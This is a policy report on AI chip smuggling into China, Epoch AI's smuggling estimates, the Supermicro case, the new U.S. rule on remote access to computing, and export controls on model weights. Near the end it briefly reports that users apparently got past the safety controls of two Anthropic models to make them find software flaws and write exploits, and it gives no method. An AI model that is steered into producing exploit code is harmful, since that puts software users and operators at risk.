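*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two likely routes for large-scale smuggling. Shell companies in third countries can buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud computing business abroad, order many more chips directly from a server maker, and send some to China. A cloud business is probably harder to catch, because the rest of its chips really are in its data center.

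*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports prosecutors' account that a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one with ten supercomputers containing H100s and one with 50 H200s. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names two Americans and two Chinese nationals as defendants in the case.

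Some smuggling attempts fail before any chips ship. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses three people of seeking chips from a California company for shipment to China through Thailand. They allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing chips that needed a license, for $170 million in October 2023. According to Gerut, one company's compliance checks stopped that deal, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

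Chips that reach China often go through dealers. Reselling them inside China still requires a license under American rules, but it isn't a crime in China, and American officials can't arrest dealers there. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing power, collects journalists' reports on these dealers. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell controlled chips. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one described an order for 2,000.

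CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may also advertise the same chips, or chips they don't yet have.

Public records show some of the buyers and routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The contracts date from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026 (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The chips were usually a small part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

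In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS also suspects that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is Chinese-owned.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named explicitly in documents. That is surely right, since a single American prosecution involves servers worth nearly 200 times as much as all 50 shipments combined. But the records don't show how much larger the whole trade is.

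WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) describes a network of 374 companies connected to these purchases, including shell companies, state-owned enterprises and defense universities. Some of the chips may have entered China lawfully. For example, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell them in China until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

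### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far involves Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that the defendants helped it prepare false documents. According to the allegations, many of the servers were assembled in the United States, and they often went through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to the company, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

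The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe all of them as smuggled. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's orders ended up there, which would mean more than $1.25 billion, but they don't give an exact total.

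Supermicro's auditors were supposed to notice if the servers were missing. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for them to inspect. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) also reports that one auditor was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at the Southeast Asian company's expense, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the replicas. According to the indictment, Sun later helped set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

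Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under an agreement with prosecutors. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

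Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that may matter to Liaw's defense. Sun's plea settles his own guilt, but not the guilt of the other two men or the number of servers that reached China.

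Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. Lotshaw's *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (2026) reports that a shareholder sued the company's directors and officers in October 2026, accusing them of enabling the scheme. Singapore is also investigating, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation. The company disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

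### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on dealers' sales inside China.

Epoch based its estimate from outside China on cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the total. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. Epoch calculated Megaspeed's figure from the gap between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites.

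Because some of the accusations may be false or exaggerated, Epoch reduced the count. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers had been diverted, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then applied a general discount, on the assumption that reports are about 80 percent accurate. We can approximate this step by taking the middle of each range:

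Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,000

All other cases: about 30,000

Total after the general discount: 191,000 × 0.8 = about 153,000

Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Its central assumption is that known cases make up 25 percent of the total, which gives 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. Epoch also ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from across each range, and got a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

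The guess about detection largely determines the answer:

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.5 million |
| 25% | about 610,000 |
| 60% | about 255,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

Epoch's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for detection, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. Epoch based the central figure partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It also argues that catching a repeat smuggler exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles tax evasion in this respect. Two cases dominate the count, so the estimate depends heavily on whether investigators have missed another scheme as large as the Supermicro one.

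The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, and for 2025 between 20 and 200. It assumed that a dealer typically sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, so the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, and Epoch guessed that about 82 percent of the chips go through dealers. For example, if 75 dealers sold an average of 2,000 chips each in a year:

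Sold by dealers: 75 × 2,000 = 150,000 chips

Total smuggled: 150,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 183,000 chips

Using this method, Epoch estimated a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents across the two years combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the estimate from outside China. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the estimate with less weight because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, which raise an average by more than very low values reduce it. For example, suppose two methods are each equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million. Each has a median of 500,000, but if we average every possible pair, the median is 650,000.

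Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates tend to be wrong for different reasons. But they share some evidence, since five of the cases Epoch lists appear in both, and chips from the Supermicro scheme may have been among those that dealers sold. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch also says it is "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is a little too confident when the interval starts at 290,000.

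Smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power if they totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth if they totaled 290,000, and more than half if they totaled 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

### Do the other estimates confirm it?

CNAS had estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though it thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, later used that estimate as a starting point to project smuggling in 2025. Epoch's comparison puts the medians side by side:

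| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, chips | 2025, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch assumed that smugglers had moved to newer models. For 2024, it assumed that about 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 percent in CNAS's estimate, and the rest older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that roughly half were from the H100 and H200 generation and half were faster B200s and B300s. Its average smuggled chip in 2025 therefore had the computing power of about 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate.

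The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result for 2024, and Epoch took its ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and for sales per dealer from CNAS. The shared evidence comes largely from a few newspaper investigations from 2024. If those reporters mostly found the bigger dealers, or if dealers exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are likely to be too high. Epoch's main new evidence is its count of diverted chips, which draws on the Supermicro indictment and Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, both of which came after the CNAS report. That count depends on the guessed detection rate.

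### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the original price of the hardware, which is a premium of 50 to 100 percent. Three large orders in its list, two of them described by the press in 2024, allow a rough check:

| Order | Resale price per chip | Original price per chip | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips for $103 million | $51,500 | $25,000 | 106% |
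| 2,400 H100s for $120 million | $50,000 | – | – |
| 4,800 chips for $230 million | $47,900 | $37,500 | 28% |

The resale prices are similar. The premiums differ mainly because Epoch's figures for the original prices differ. Prices per chip are approximate because buyers get whole servers, which vary in memory and networking equipment.

Prices in China have since risen steeply. The server with eight H200s that Reuters priced at about $900,000 in October 2026 cost more than $110,000 per chip. A year earlier it cost about a third as much, or less than $40,000 per chip. Buyers had paid more than that for H100s in the orders above, even though the H200 is a better chip. The premium therefore seems to have shrunk by late 2025 and then risen again, unless ordinary prices outside China moved just as much.

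### The H20 ban of 2025

Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, before the United States began requiring a license for it in April 2025. The United States relented in July. In the three months between, more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips entered China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of them.

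Buyers didn't simply replace their H20s with smuggled H20s. The B200, Nvidia's much faster new chip, was both the most sought after and widely available. Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the computing power of all the H20s that China had imported:

Smuggled chips: $1 billion ÷ 44,000 = about $23,000 per H100-equivalent

Legal H20s: $18 billion ÷ 220,000 = about $82,000 per H100-equivalent

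Even with a smuggler's markup, a B200 could offer more computing power for the money than the H20, which Nvidia sold legally. The comparison exaggerates the B200's advantage, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its TPP suggests. But the advantage still helps explain why chips were smuggled before the H20 ban, when companies could buy as many H20s as Nvidia would sell them.

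The ban probably increased smuggling, but we can't tell by how much, because smugglers began moving B200s at about the same time, and these would have attracted buyers anyway. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment also dates from the ban period, although the alleged scheme started in 2023. Some of those servers may be included in the Financial Times's $1 billion, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

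Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restriction on H20 exports. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not determine whether smuggling rose again.

### What Nvidia says

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. A year later the company had dropped that position, telling Gerut that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Patel reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it follows the export rules and can't see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorized channels.

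A lack of support makes large systems harder to run, but judging by the prices, buyers still seem to find smuggled chips well worth having. American officials also seem unconvinced by Nvidia's checks on its customers. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they pointed to gaps in these checks.

Huang resigned in November 2026, after reports that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of working for Beijing. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* quotes Nvidia as having "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets were compromised. Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to oversee a full count of its chips.

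Nvidia's accounts show little about smuggling. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026. That figure wouldn't include sales to a front company in Singapore or Malaysia.

Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, claims that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January. As Benzinga describes it, the figure includes both illegal diversion and sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those sales may have been legal.

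### Smuggling in 2026

CNAS's estimate covers only 2024, and those from ChinaTalk and Epoch stop at the end of 2025. The evidence since then is fragmentary. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for chips including A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, though some of these chips may have been in China for years. Constantin reports that around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

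Epoch thought smuggling might decline after the authorities disrupted several large operations and the United States formally relaxed its rules. But few of the H200s that BIS approved have arrived, and higher prices in China give smugglers more reason to take the risk. However, prices may also have risen because the arrests made chips harder to smuggle.

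## Can a license cover computing power that is rented rather than shipped?

Instead of smuggling a chip, a Chinese company could rent one in a Malaysian data center and send its work there over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the limits on shipping chips.

Cloud companies had good reason to think this was legal, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations. According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS also didn't think remote access alone would break the rule that Americans need a license for services they know will help build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. The blog adds that a foreign data center would rarely know that a customer was designing a weapon.

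### How much computing Chinese companies rented

The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat spent about $100 million on 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, for use by INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says Indosat completed the purchase only after finding INF Tech as a customer. Lawyers said at the time that the arrangement would have been illegal only if INF Tech had used the chips for military intelligence or weapons.

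Tencent rented on a larger scale from Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into data centers. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays the Financial Times, Datasection ordered 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka and a first batch of 10,000 B300s for one in Sydney. Tencent was to be the main user of both. At about 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300, the two orders come to

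5,000 × 36,000 + 10,000 × 54,000 = 720 million TPP, or about 45,500 H100-equivalents.

That is about 7 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and it comes from one customer's dealings with one provider. Journalists found these deals by chance, so we can't use them to estimate the total. Nvidia also applied to send more than 1.1 million chips to Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications, but they suggest that Chinese demand for computing there was much larger than these deals account for.

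Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips. The H200 is the fastest Nvidia chip they can realistically get a license to import, and a B300 has more than three times its TPP.

### What the new rule requires

Section 744.24 of the export regulations took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a listed chip or server now needs a license if they know it is going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted destinations. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that it is going to such a data center (National Law Review, 2026). American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt. The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in Virginia.

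**The threshold.** It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, but far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. The National Law Review made these estimates:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

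BIS counts only the computing power that companies from restricted destinations can use, but it adds up the amounts available to all of them. A data center with 20,000 H100s stays below the threshold if it rents 700 of them to one Chinese company, but exceeds it if it rents 300 to each of three Chinese companies.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a lease doesn't affect whether a data center crosses the threshold. A data center that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a week crosses it, but one that rents out 700 for a year does not, even though the customer gets more than 45 times as much computing.

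**Linked data centers.** BIS also adds up the computing power of separate sites that share work, even if they are connected only digitally. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, but BIS would count 12.7 million if the two sites share work.

A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, unless BIS treats the customer's own network as a link. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data quickly. It would work better for running finished models, since separate groups of chips can serve different users.

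If a Japanese operator buys servers for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though the servers have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient about this.

Suppliers must ask a data center about its customer checks, which have to cover whether anyone in a restricted destination directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from escaping the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Suppliers must keep records of what they learn. If they get no answer, BIS presumes that they know of a forbidden use unless they resolve the doubt before shipping, so they can't protect themselves by not asking.

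A data center can provide any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest existing products, posts or videos, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the computing serves no other purpose. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exemption on the grounds that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips could train a language model at other times, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well their use is checked.

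Data centers that already provided this much computing to companies from restricted destinations have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, and many chip companies reported waiting much longer, so even an operator that applied in the first week could miss the deadline. BIS reviews these applications case by case and may refuse them.

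### Does the 2018 act cover a service?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but a Chinese customer who logs in to a server in Malaysia doesn't receive the server. BIS therefore licenses the hardware according to how its holder will use it, as it already does for chips that would serve military intelligence, and calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists BIS's concerns, including faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

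WilmerHale objects that BIS seems to be regulating the computing service as well as the hardware, even when a foreign company provides the service. This objection is fairly weak when a supplier is about to ship a server, because BIS has long been able to ask what an exported item is for. It is stronger for existing data centers. If their chips arrived lawfully and their use hasn't changed, it is hard to see which export or transfer a license would authorize, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify one.

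BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this power by adding remote access to the activities it can license and penalize under the 2018 act. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill (Wise, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such broad authority over an international service. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would write "remote access" into the 2018 act alongside exports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

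WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. That is reasonable evidence of what BIS believed, but weaker evidence of what the 2018 act means, since an agency may back a bill to remove doubt. A law on remote access could also go further than the new rule by covering data centers inside the United States, which BIS can't reach by licensing exports.

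Another complaint is that BIS put the rule into force without first asking for public comments. BIS cited the 2018 act as its authority for doing so (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. By late November, it had posted instructions for claiming an exclusion on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026), and warned that the instructions might change.

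### Was some of this renting already illegal?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims that some of these arrangements have needed a license since 2023. A rule it published that October required one for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted destination. BIS now reads those words to include chips that such a company bought indirectly, and chips in a data center where it remotely used more than 50 percent of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the requirement "has never been limited" to deliveries to such companies. BIS also tells companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

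The older control has no TPP threshold, so the two can catch different data centers:

- A data center has 400 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese company. That is only 4.7 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it is 75 percent of the computing, so the older control applies on BIS's reading.
- A data center has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. That is only 10 percent of the computing, but at 15.8 million TPP it exceeds the new threshold.

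Nvidia may have known about the 50 percent test before BIS published it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a report that Nvidia had told data centers to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their capacity. Under the new rule, staying within that limit no longer protects a large data center.

The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing sold as a service. BIS guidance on the older requirement, issued May 31, 2026, did not settle the matter either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the guidance concerned Chinese-owned companies abroad that receive the chips themselves. BIS could have mentioned remote users then, less than six months before it announced that the requirement had always covered some of them.

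The wording does give BIS some support, because Indosat bought its racks after INF Tech had agreed to use them, and so arguably bought them "for" INF Tech. This is harder to argue about an operator that bought its servers before finding Chinese customers. In either case, a company that BIS accused of a past violation could reply that the agency's own advice had given it no fair warning.

### Canceled leases and nervous landlords

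Within days of the announcement, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to rent B300s in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which relays a report in The Information based on two unnamed people, says that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price, or $75 million, in advance. The usual share is around 15 percent, which would have been $22.5 million. The larger advance suggests that Moonshot badly wanted the chips.

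Moonshot also suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Before the rule, the company had been discussing clusters of 8,000 or more chips with at least one European data center. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions could slow the development of new Chinese models in the short term.

Data center owners may lose less than their Chinese customers if American rules change. Datasection's contracts allowed it to withdraw in that case, and the company said in late 2025 that other customers would be easy to find. At worst, it expected to stop operating for about a week.

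Data center companies have also started to scrutinize their tenants more closely. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singapore data center company, is ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed that rented 18 megawatts of capacity. DayOne began contacting its lenders on November 24, just after BIS had added Megaspeed to the Entity List, so the new rule was probably not the main cause. Another data center company had removed Megaspeed as a tenant in February, and American banks then tightened the terms of their loans to that company's Malaysian site.

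The rule may also push some buyers toward smuggled chips. While renting seemed legal, a company that needed computing power had less reason to pay a smuggler for hardware.

### What can a data center find out about its customers?

A data center operator can easily measure how many chips each account uses, which is most of what it needs to apply the threshold. It can also ask for company registrations and shareholders' names, and see which bank account pays. These checks would identify Moonshot or Tencent if either signed the contract in its own name.

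Intermediaries make this harder. NowNaw, a Tokyo company, was reportedly the intermediary between Datasection and Tencent. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises operators to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a company from a restricted destination. If a Singapore software firm with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, its ownership records will look ordinary. The operator would have to learn about the client from the firm's contracts, which the firm may not want to show.

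Monitoring what customers compute would help only a little. Many customers rent whole servers, run their own software on them, and don't want the provider to read their data. Even a provider that could see a training run in progress wouldn't necessarily know who had ordered the model.

The supplier is even further from the customers and has to rely on what the data center reports about them. If the data center passes on convincing false papers, an honest supplier does not know of a forbidden use and breaks no rule. Britain's exchange control had a similar weakness, because banks could match an invoice to a payment without knowing whether the price was true.

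Much therefore depends on whether data centers want to find out. An operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to do so, because BIS can cut off its supply. The threat matters less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs. BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements. That gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to check operators that BIS can't easily inspect itself.

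## Can the export of model weights be licensed?

The US government has twice required licenses for AI models, and neither requirement lasted. BIS published a rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before it let foreigners use two of its models, and withdrew the order 18 days later. The rule covered copies of the weights, while the order also covered use of the models over the internet.

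### Control entry 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule, better known for its country caps on chips, also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, the entry covered a model's weights if

- the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model,
- the developer had not published the weights, and
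- the model was stronger than the best model with published weights.

Suppose an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful 16-bit operations a second during training, which is roughly 40 percent of its maximum. A developer with 20,000 of them would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

Only a few companies could afford to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations in 2025 will take a quarter of that in 2027, and its weights will fall below the threshold.

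The rule exempted weaker closed models because a license achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something better for free. The exemption also meant that foreign companies could narrow the control. If a Chinese company released a very strong model for free download, every weaker closed American model would drop out of entry 4E091.

Exporters needed a license to export the weights to any destination, and BIS planned to review applications with a presumption of denial. Under an exception, companies from the United States and close allies did not have to apply if they protected any weights they stored abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that a new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights produced outside the United States.

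BIS also worried about foreign companies that train models in the United States. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud providers that weights might leave the country without a license "due to their digital nature". For example, the American subsidiary of a foreign company could rent chips in Virginia, train a model there and send the weights to its parent company.

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. BIS dropped enforcement two days earlier on Kessler's instruction, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 rule then removed entry 4E091, its exception and its foreign direct product rule.

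The November rule still allows Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States. Entry 4E091 would have required a license to then send a sufficiently powerful model back to China, but it has been removed and no equivalent has replaced it.

### The order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including foreigners in the United States and even its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safety controls. Users could reportedly get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and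 common to other AI models.

Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that licenses were no longer necessary for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

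BIS often writes privately to an exporter to require a license, as it did to Nvidia about the H20. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters usually concern particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of the one to Anthropic unprecedented. It was also unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected political motives, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

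The order was open to legal challenge on three grounds:

- **The item.** The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified what the models were necessary for.
- **Access.** Anthropic's customers sent requests to its servers and received answers without getting the weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.
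- **Geography.** The letter relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce's withdrawal left these questions open, so a developer can't be sure it won't receive a similar letter.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled and could cut off every user at once. American firms normally can't switch off an H100 in a warehouse in Shenzhen. Commerce had wanted to exclude only foreigners, but the cutoff shut out Americans too.

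A government can also ask for cooperation without requiring a license. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government. It said it was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step.

### What American and foreign law covers now

Published weights generally fall outside the export regulations. Closed weights have no entry of their own, so a developer can probably send them to most customers abroad without a license. It may still need one if the recipient is on the Entity List, the destination is under a broad embargo, or the developer knows the recipient will use the model for weapons of mass destruction. This assumes that weights count as software or technology under the regulations, and BIS hasn't fully explained whether they do.

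BIS also restricts some models through its hardware controls. For example, it set a condition in January 2026 on sharing weights trained on H200s in China. According to Holland & Knight, the control on rented computing also applies when a customer from an unrestricted destination uses that computing to provide models to a company from a restricted one.

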